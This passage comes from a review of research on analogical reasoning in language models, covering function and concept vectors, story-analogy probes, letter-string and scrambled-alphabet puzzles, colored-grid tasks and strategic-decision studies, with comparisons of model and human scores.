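How abstract this machinery is depends on what changes between the prompts. Yang and colleagues changed the tokens but kept the layout. They also found that their symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce "function vectors". Other researchers had identified these vectors in 2024 as compact representations of a task that can make a model perform it. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) changed the layout and the language, using seven relations and four models with 7 to 72 billion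 parameters. A relation's function vectors from open questions were nearly unrelated to those from multiple-choice questions. In each model, none of the five heads that mattered most for function vectors was among the five that mattered most for concept vectors.

The researchers then added each kind of vector to the activations of Llama-3.1-70B as it read a mixture of two tasks, giving opposites and translating into French. For the word "salty", the model without an added vector gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most probability after they added a vector for "opposite".

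| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | Start of a French word, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | Opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The concept vector represented "opposite" in every format, while the function vector also encoded the format of its source. But concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors, and in the 2025 study the ones from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect. Concept vectors also barely worked without solved examples in the prompt, where they made the 70-billion-parameter model answer correctly 2% of the time, compared with 58% for function vectors.

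The attention heads that encode a relation most abstractly are mostly not the heads with the most influence on the model's answer. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors may detect a relation that other heads then apply, or that they may belong to a backup circuit that normally has little effect. Either way, finding an abstract relation in a model's activations is weak evidence that the model used it to answer.

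### Whether the parts line up

All these tasks fix the mapping in advance. In "A is to B as C is to D", the layout pairs A with C, and in the ABA task each example puts its tokens in the same places. The layout of a story does not show which of its parts match those of another story, so Lee and colleagues used stories to study alignment. They gave the 360 questions of StoryAnalogy-MCQ to chat versions of Llama-2-13B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B. They kept only the right answer and the near distractor, asked every question in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose correctly both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Gemma scored 61%, Qwen 55% and Llama 42%.

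Lee and colleagues paired each base story with the right answer and with the distractor, and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of pair apart from Qwen's activations. Accuracy rose with depth and averaged 82.9% in layers 20 to 30, where guessing would score 50%. They conclude that the model separates analogy from similar wording. But the probe could have done well by detecting shared nouns alone, because the distractors share nouns with the base and the right answers mostly don't. The researchers had dropped the random distractors, which share neither nouns nor structure with the base. Pairing those with the base as well would have shown whether the probe had learned to detect structure or shared nouns.

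Their other measure, the mutual alignment score, compares two stories token by token. Two tokens count as a match if each is the other's closest counterpart by cosine similarity in a given layer:

alignment score = number of mutual matches / number of tokens in the shorter story

In one example, "water" in the base matches "air" in the other story, and "house" matches "lungs". If another base word were also closest to "air", the two would not count as a match, because "air" is closer to "water".

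When Qwen answered correctly, the base aligned better with the right answer than with the distractor, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, the distractor aligned better in most layers. This is better evidence than the probe result, because shared nouns should make the distractor align better. But as Khojasteh and colleagues point out, the right answers in this test often copy the base's sentence pattern, and words in the same grammatical position may have similar activations for that reason alone. Those questions might also be easier for the model, in which case good alignment and right answers would occur together without one causing the other.

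A more basic limit is that the score, like Turney's parts score, adds up matches between single parts without checking whether "water" relates to "house" as "air" relates to "lungs". A token's activations reflect the rest of the story, so some relational information may enter through them, but the score can't show how much. Lee and colleagues also changed activations only in the four-part analogies, so their story results are correlational. McGovern and colleagues' probes scored close to chance on ARN's longer stories.

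One could test alignment more directly by swapping the activations of two characters in a candidate story, so that the boss takes the worker's role and vice versa. If the model relies on a consistent mapping, it should rate a true analogy lower after the swap. The swap should hardly affect a model that compares only morals or topics.

### The argument that language models do not map

Alessio Donvito and Antonio Lieto argue in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* that language models do not enforce two basic features of structural mapping, one-to-one pairing and parallel connectivity. Parallel connectivity means that if two relations match, the things they connect must match in the same order. If "the dog chases the cat" matches "the police chase the thief", the dog must match the police and the cat must match the thief.

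They rank the systems by checking each one against six constraints from theories of analogy and metaphor. A system's structural score is the sum of the weights of the constraints it satisfies.

| Constraint | Weight | Structure-Mapping Engine | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one mapping | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Parallel connectivity | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Systematicity | 0.3 | Yes | No, provisionally |
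| Projecting new inferences onto the target | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Two constraints from a theory of metaphor | 0.4 | No | No |
| Structural score | | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Changing any one weight by 30% doesn't affect the ranking, but changing the yes and no entries would. If language models satisfied the first three constraints, they would tie with the Structure-Mapping Engine, so the ranking depends on what happens inside the language models.

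One of Donvito and Lieto's two reasons for the "no" entries is that nothing in a language model's design restricts which parts can correspond. That is true, but training can produce mechanisms that nobody designed. In the circuit that Yang and colleagues found, a role selects the token that fills it, and changing the role changes the token. This is a limited instance of parallel connectivity, covering one relation (sameness) in a fixed layout. Donvito and Lieto are also inconsistent about whether an explicit mechanism is required. They credit language models with projecting inferences because the models behave as if they do, while granting that the models build no explicit mapping. But they deny that the models pair parts one-to-one, partly because the models have no explicit mechanism for it.

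The other reason is that GPT-4 and similar models often chose structurally wrong answers on a test with over 400 scientific analogies and confusing distractors, and other researchers found that answers varied when they reworded the prompt or added distractions. These findings show that the models are unreliable, but a wrong choice between options doesn't show which parts a model paired, or whether it paired one part with two others. People's scores also fell when Lewis and Mitchell reworded the story analogies, and few psychologists would conclude from this that people don't map. A better test is to ask for the pairs. When Jacob and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, it sometimes returned something that was not a valid mapping, which supports Donvito and Lieto for that older model.

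The internal evidence doesn't refute their argument either. Lee and colleagues' alignment score pairs parts of two stories that are each other's best match. Such pairs are one-to-one by definition, whatever the stories, so the score can't show whether the model itself limits each part to one partner.

YARN enforces one-to-one pairing and still scored below chance on ARN's far analogies with small models, so such pairing does not guarantee success. By Donvito and Lieto's list, however, YARN satisfies only part of Gentner's theory, because it has neither parallel connectivity between events nor any preference for connected systems. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how a program that enforced all of these constraints would perform on stories.

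Even such a program would fail on ARN items like the pastor and the devout father if it mapped only events. A large model that gets these items right must be matching something more general than events, but nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can check whether GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 does this by aligning the parts of a shared causal rule or by comparing two summaries.

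## Transfer to unfamiliar symbols and domains

Someone who understands an analogy can apply it to things they have never seen. Story tests don't check this well, because jobs, families and breakups are familiar from language models' training text. Puzzles made of letters and invented symbols remove most of that familiarity. Since 2022, researchers have used these puzzles to debate whether language models reason by analogy or reuse patterns from their training text.

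### Letter strings

Douglas Hofstadter, one of the critics of the Structure-Mapping Engine, proposed letter-string analogies in the 1980s. One such puzzle asks what i j k l should change to if a b c d changes to a b c e. Most people answer i j k m, because they read the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". "Replace the last letter with e" also fits the example, so the puzzle has no single correct answer, but researchers usually accept only the answer that follows the more abstract rule.

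Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a new set of these puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. The puzzles used six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter or sorting letters into order. The researchers made some puzzles harder by also altering the target, for example by doubling every letter or reversing the sequence. They called these alterations generalizations and combined up to three in one puzzle.

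GPT-3 saw no solved examples, yet its odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students', mainly because it did better on puzzles without generalizations. The same kinds of puzzle were hard for both, with a correlation of 0.70 between their scores. GPT-3 also did well when the change had to carry over from letters to words, as in "a b c becomes a b d, so what does cold cool warm become?" It beat 40 students on grids of digits with a missing entry. The researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text. In a replication with the same main title, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) confirmed the digit-grid results with Mixtral-8x7B, a model anyone can download.

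### Reordered alphabets

Damian Hodel and Jevin West argued in 2023 that GPT-3 might owe its success to the large amount of web text that lists or uses the alphabet in its usual order, and showed that it did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell ran larger tests for *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new positions, or replaced the alphabet with an ordered list of other symbols. The prompt included the new alphabet in full, so anyone who understood the rule as "the next letter" could apply it.

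The table shows the share of correct answers by 263 people and by three models, averaged over ordinary and altered alphabets. The last two rows leave out the symbol alphabets.

| Generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

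On puzzles without generalizations, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the altered alphabets, especially the symbols. But people also struggled when a puzzle combined symbols with one generalization, and on the hardest puzzles both people and models did badly with every alphabet. So the evidence that people transfer the rule and models don't is mostly from the simplest puzzles.

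On the digit grids, by contrast, replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed anyone's score, and GPT-4 still outscored people, 79.2% to 70.4%. But when Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell away from the bottom right corner, GPT-4 fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, although it could always identify where the empty cell was. People's scores rose from 71.5% to 77.1%.

The symbol grids had no rules about increasing or decreasing digits, because the symbols had no order. The finding that unfamiliar symbols did no harm therefore covers only rules about which symbols appeared where. Most letter-string puzzles, by contrast, require the solver to use an order that appears only in the prompt.

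### Whether the models failed at counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models had trouble with counting, not analogy. To notice that one letter comes two places after another in a scrambled alphabet, a solver has to work out their positions. When they asked GPT-4 for the interval between two letters, using intervals from −2 to 2, it was right only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than picking one of those intervals at random.

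They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. They used a scrambled alphabet that starts with x y l k w b f z t and has the run q a h v g m further on. In one puzzle, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. The 2024 preprint of the paper, also by Webb, Holyoak and Lu, prints the model's solution:

1. GPT-4 wrote code to look up each letter's position, counting from 0. This gave 12, 13, 14, 15 for the original string and 12, 13, 14, 17 for the changed one.
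2. It concluded that the last letter moves two places forward.
3. It found f at position 6, moved to position 8, which is t, and answered k w b t.

The prompt did not mention code or positions. With code, GPT-4 did about as well as the 196 people who solved the same kinds of puzzle. Without code, it got 21.7% right, and the version that could run code got 22.5% right when the researchers told it not to. Written reasoning alone helped a little, but the model still did much worse than people.

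The reply gives fairly good evidence against the suspicion that GPT-4 had memorized the answers. Hodel and West had published the puzzles before the model's training cutoff, but GPT-4 with code did almost as well on a new alphabet.

Counting is less convincing as a complete explanation. Lewis and Mitchell had found that their models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in each fictional alphabet, which is all a solver needs for the simplest successor puzzles. In the preprint, GPT-4 with code also failed all 20 puzzles in which the change corrects an out-of-place letter. In 16 of them, its answer followed a rule that fit the example but wasn't the one the researchers intended.

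Webb and colleagues acknowledge that people don't need code to count a list, but argue that turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is a normal part of human analogy. That is a reasonable defense of the model and code together, but it doesn't show that the model could have solved the puzzles by itself.

### Children, Greek letters and keyboard symbols

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) made the puzzles simple enough for children aged 7 to 9. Everyone solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then equivalent puzzles in Greek letters and in an ordered list of keyboard symbols.

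| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Changing the alphabet made no significant difference to adults or children, but every model did worse on Greek and worse still on symbols. When the researchers tested each rule separately, the models could repeat a character in any alphabet. In the symbol list, all of them had trouble with rules that required the previous symbol or the one two places ahead. This fits the earlier finding that Llama-3.1 seems to lack a general internal representation of "next" and "previous".

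Claude 3.5 answered direct questions about the order of symbols about equally well in all three alphabets, but its analogy score still fell from 68% to 46%. The models also made a mistake that people didn't. If a b changes to a c c, then g h should change to g i i, but the models sometimes copied the letters literally and answered g c c. Depending on the model, 5% to 21% of answers were of this kind.

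One disadvantage for the models was that they could write at most 10 tokens per answer, which left no room to count or reason in writing. The scores therefore measure how well they answered immediately, and Webb and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 did worst when it answered immediately.

### Newer models on the scrambled alphabet

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, November 2026) returned to the scrambled alphabet from the 2025 reply and tested five newer models on 1,200 puzzles each. In half of the puzzles, the relevant letters were next to each other in the alphabet (interval 1), and in the other half they were two places apart (interval 2).

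| Model | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

People in the 2025 study scored 51.5% at interval 2, and four of the five models scored higher. GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% at interval 1 even on its low reasoning setting. Long and colleagues don't mention a code tool, so the models apparently worked out the positions in their own reasoning.

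A language model can solve analogies in a scrambled alphabet almost perfectly, which settles the narrow question that started the dispute. The failures of 2023 and 2024 were therefore not a permanent limit of the technology. The counting explanation also seems more plausible now, because models with room to reason do well on the same kind of puzzle.

The evidence that models can transfer a rule to something really new is weaker. All 1,200 puzzles use one alphabet, which has been online since 2023. Memorizing that many answers seems unlikely, but a model may have been trained on similar puzzles, and this test can't distinguish the effect of that training from a general ability. Using a freshly shuffled alphabet for every puzzle would be an easy improvement. The test also leaves out generalizations and invented symbols, which were hardest for older models and, in combination, for people.

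The gaps between models are also hard to interpret. At interval 2, Kimi-K3 scored 48% on puzzles that require correcting a misplaced letter, GLM-5.3 scored 7% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 3%. GPT-4 with code always failed these puzzles, usually by following another valid rule. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the expected answer, so some of the newer models' errors may also be reasonable alternatives. They also used each provider's default settings for every model except GPT-5.4, so the amount of reasoning varied between models.

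Mitchell remained skeptical in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), arguing that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition and that AI works through mechanisms unlike those of people. Both claims are compatible with a score of 99% on one puzzle family.

### From word meanings to symbol patterns

Letter-string puzzles don't involve meaning, but *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces puzzles that carry a relation from meaningful words to meaningless strings. For example, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C. The string for "oval" should be c c, because an oval relates to a circle roughly as a rectangle relates to a square.

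GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B did not score significantly lower than university students on the basic version. The researchers then changed the puzzles in ways that showed what the models and students each relied on.

| Version of the puzzle | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Same examples in a different order | No drop | Large drop for all three |
| One irrelevant example added | 25 points lower | 25 points lower |
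| Strings only, no words | 90% | GPT-4 90%, Claude 3 80%, Llama 50% |
| Unrelated words beside the strings | 15 points lower than the basic version | Claude 3 50 points lower, GPT-4 40 to 60 points lower |
| Solvable only by using the words | 70% | Claude 3 70%, GPT-4 and Llama 35% |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 could complete the pattern from the strings alone, but they did much worse when unrelated words such as "banana" and "fireplace" appeared beside the same kind of pattern. Most students noticed that the words were irrelevant and ignored them. Only 14 students took these versions, so their score is uncertain, but the models' drops are too large to dismiss.

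Students were also misled when only the last word was unrelated, as when "lime" replaced "oval". Their score was about half what it was with the strings alone. People apparently keep using the words' meanings once these have proved useful, but can do without them when the words make no sense from the start.

The last row of the table comes from puzzles like this one: "pants" goes with H # H, "glove" with X # X, "torso" with V, "shirt" with V # V and "head" with M. The answer for "hat" is M # M, because a piece of clothing is written as its body part's letter on both sides of a #. The strings alone leave four plausible answers, so guessing among them scores 25%. GPT-4 and Llama did only slightly better, which suggests that they had solved many of the easier puzzles from the strings rather than from the relation between the words.

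In a second experiment, the string depended on properties of each word. A horse might be represented by four asterisks, a chicken by two exclamation marks and an ant by six exclamation marks. The symbol shows whether the animal is a mammal and the number of symbols is its number of legs, so a human is two asterisks. The best model did at least as well as the students in every version, and better when the rule combined two properties. The task requires picking out which of a word's many properties matter, a large part of finding an analogy.

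### Why far analogies may be harder for a network

People and language models both do better on near word analogies, such as "nose is to smell as tongue is to taste", than on far ones, such as "nose is to smell as antenna is to signal". In *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks* (2025), Russin, Kim and colleagues asked whether this gap could come simply from how often words appear together in training.

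In one study, small networks of the type used in language models were trained on an artificial set of about 159,000 analogies. Each of 25 tokens had a hidden position on a 5-by-5 grid, and the relation between two tokens was the step from one position to the other. In a valid analogy, both pairs shared the same step, as in the parallelogram rule for word analogies. The networks were not given the positions and had to infer them from the analogies.

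The researchers also divided the tokens into two groups. Most training analogies used tokens from a single group, and a small share mixed the two groups to represent far analogies. The networks learned to solve new analogies within a group, but failed on new mixed ones when fewer than about 1 in 1,000 training examples were mixed. They did well on mixed analogies when the relation was visible in the text, such as brackets added around a token.

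When a tenth of the training examples required the network to produce a token for the shared relation before giving the answer, it could solve mixed analogies even if these were very rare in training. The intermediate step lets the network work out the relation from the first pair and then apply it to the third token. Both steps are familiar, so the network doesn't have to directly combine tokens that rarely appeared together in training.

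Something similar could produce the near-far gap in language models. Words from the same domain often occur together, so training gives a model many examples of how they relate, while "nose" and "antenna" rarely share a sentence. Five Llama models tested on 60 word analogies all did better on near analogies than far ones. Chain-of-thought tended to raise scores on far analogies, but the effect varied by model, and Llama-2-70B did worse with it.

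The same explanation may apply to stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on ARN's far analogies when they stated a story's proverb before choosing an answer. This step is similar to producing the relation token, because it names the shared relation in words that suit both stories.

Rarity can't explain everything. A model that lacks practice with a combination should end up guessing, but several models scored well below chance on far analogies with near distractors. Something was actively leading them to the wrong story. Russin and colleagues call one such effect interference, and they studied it in people. They combined two analogies into one puzzle, for example "library is to book as stable is to horse" and "story is to building as layer is to cake", and hid which words belonged together. "Story" goes naturally with "book" and "library" with "building", so the wrong pairing looks right.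 To choose such puzzles, they measured how much more similar the wrong pairs were than the right ones:

interference = sim(a₁, b₂) + sim(a₂, b₁) − sim(a₁, b₁) − sim(a₂, b₂)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the first two words of one analogy, and a₂ and b₂ are the first two words of the other. A positive score means that surface similarity favors the wrong pairing. People who could display one possible pairing at a time switched between the two pairings more often when the score was high. They were checking the alternatives in turn, and a model that answers immediately can't write out such checks.

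### From physical events to colored grids

ARCANA, a set of 200 colored-grid puzzles that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, tests another kind of far analogy. Each task gives three to five examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver must draw the result for a new grid. In the melting task, teal cells are ice, blue cells are cold water and red cells are hot water. The ice melts only where it touches hot water, both then turn into cold water, and the number of cells stays the same.

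| Solver | Exactly right | Allowing small drawing mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| People, one attempt | 58.35% | 68.96% |
| GPT 5.2, any of 12 attempts | 48.33% | 51.20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, any of 12 attempts | 29.19% | 43.06% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, any of 12 attempts | 18.66% | 24.88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, any of 12 attempts | 7.18% | 8.61% |

The comparison favors the models, since a task counts as solved if any of a model's 12 attempts succeeded, while each person had one attempt. At least six people tried each task, and for 93.5% of tasks at least two of them succeeded. By this measure, which also pools attempts, the gap between GPT 5.2 and people is much wider than ten points. However, people differ in what they know, unlike repeated runs of the same model.

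The result is less certain for several reasons. One researcher graded every answer by hand. The participants were undergraduates who would recognize most of the physical events, but some tasks were obscure even to them. Only one of six people solved the task based on Kepler's second law. The models used default reasoning settings, which may have lowered their scores. Claude Opus 4.5 matched GPT-5.2 when ranking ARN's stories but scored only a seventh as high on ARCANA, which suggests that ARCANA measures much more than the ability to see an analogy.

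Participants had to name what each grid represented, and those who named it correctly were more likely to draw the right answer, with a moderate correlation of 0.39. Among the models, Gemini 3 Pro recognized the analogy in every pulley task and solved 67% of them, while GPT 5.2 recognized it in none and solved none. On these tasks, GPT 5.2 seems to have failed to find the analogy, not only to draw the result.

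### Choosing which past case to use

Outside the laboratory, people usually have to find the right base for an analogy themselves. A manager who compares a new business with a familiar one, for example, has to choose from many possible comparisons and reject those that don't fit. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, a study in *Strategy Science*, tested this with two base stories and two business problems.

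In one story, a doctor splits a beam of radiation into weaker beams that converge on the target. This story matches a problem about supplying a factory. The other story, about dolphins, illustrates survivorship bias, the mistake of judging only from the cases that survived, and matches a problem about a staff training program. The researchers gave both stories to 199 business students, then asked each student to solve one problem. They did the same with eight language models, running each 16 times per condition.

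They used two measures. Precision is the share of a solver's analogies that fit, and recall is the share of fitting analogies that the solver used:

precision = right uses / (right uses + wrong uses)

recall = right uses / (right uses + missed uses)

Of the 59 students who saw the training problem without a hint, 13 used the dolphin story. None of the 48 who saw the factory problem used it. Precision was therefore 100% and recall 22%. For the radiation story, three students used it correctly, four used it for the wrong problem and 45 missed it, so precision was 43% and recall 6%.

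When the instructions mentioned that one of the stories could help, students reached a precision of 70% to 75% and a recall of 20% to 40%. The models' recall rose to nearly 100%, but many also applied the wrong story, and precision varied widely. Models that reason before answering came closest to people's precision, reaching 90% in some cases. With the hint, they also solved at least 60% of the problems, while students solved 8.7% of the factory problems and 37% of the training problems.

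Perfect recall is not impressive by itself, because a model that claimed to use both stories every time would also reach 100%, with a precision of 50%. The researchers think the hint may have led the models to treat an analogy as required. Several reasoning models gave coherent but wrong answers. They took the split radiation beams to mean that one training program does not suit everyone and recommended a separate program for each department, which has nothing to do with survivorship bias.

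The experiment has only two stories and two problems, and 16 runs of the same prompt are not 16 independent solvers. GPT-5 scored the solutions by comparing them with the expected chain of causes, so it could have marked a good solution wrong for using other ideas. The precision results still add information that the story tests don't provide, because one candidate in those tests is always right and a system never has to reject both.

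### What explicit mapping can do with unfamiliar parts

A program like the Structure-Mapping Engine can handle an invented alphabet as easily as the ordinary one if someone supplies the structure. Suppose a b c d changes to a b c e, and someone tells the program that d is the last letter before the change, e is the last letter after it, and e is the successor of d. They also tell it that l is the last letter of i j k l. The program can match d with l because both fill the same role, and infer that the new last letter is the successor of l. A lookup in the alphabet then gives m. The steps are the same for invented symbols because the program matches the names of relations, not the symbols.

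Embeddings lack this advantage. An embedding of a letter or symbol reflects its use in ordinary text, not its place in an alphabet that a researcher has just made up. A program that compared v and m by their embeddings would be comparing the letters as they are ordinarily used. Turney's LRME has the same problem, because no web page relates two symbols through a newly invented alphabet.

Programs like YARN and FAME are better suited to new names than to new relations. A story about an invented creature that steals food still contains a theft, which a language model can label and an embedding can represent. A new relation is harder to handle because its label has to come from existing vocabulary.

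A language model can also supply the structure. GPT-4 did this when it wrote code to turn scrambled letters into positions, which reduced the rule to simple arithmetic. Chen and colleagues built a system for ARCANA that similarly divides the work between language models and code. Gemini 3 Pro suggests what a grid might represent, and GPT 5.2 writes a program for the rule. The system then runs the program on the examples and revises the interpretation or the code if the results are wrong. It solved 9 of 17 tasks, most of which the models had rarely or never solved when prompted directly.

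This works because the puzzles come with examples that show whether a rule is right. With two stories, a program can confirm that every event has a partner, but it can't run the mapping to test whether the analogy holds.
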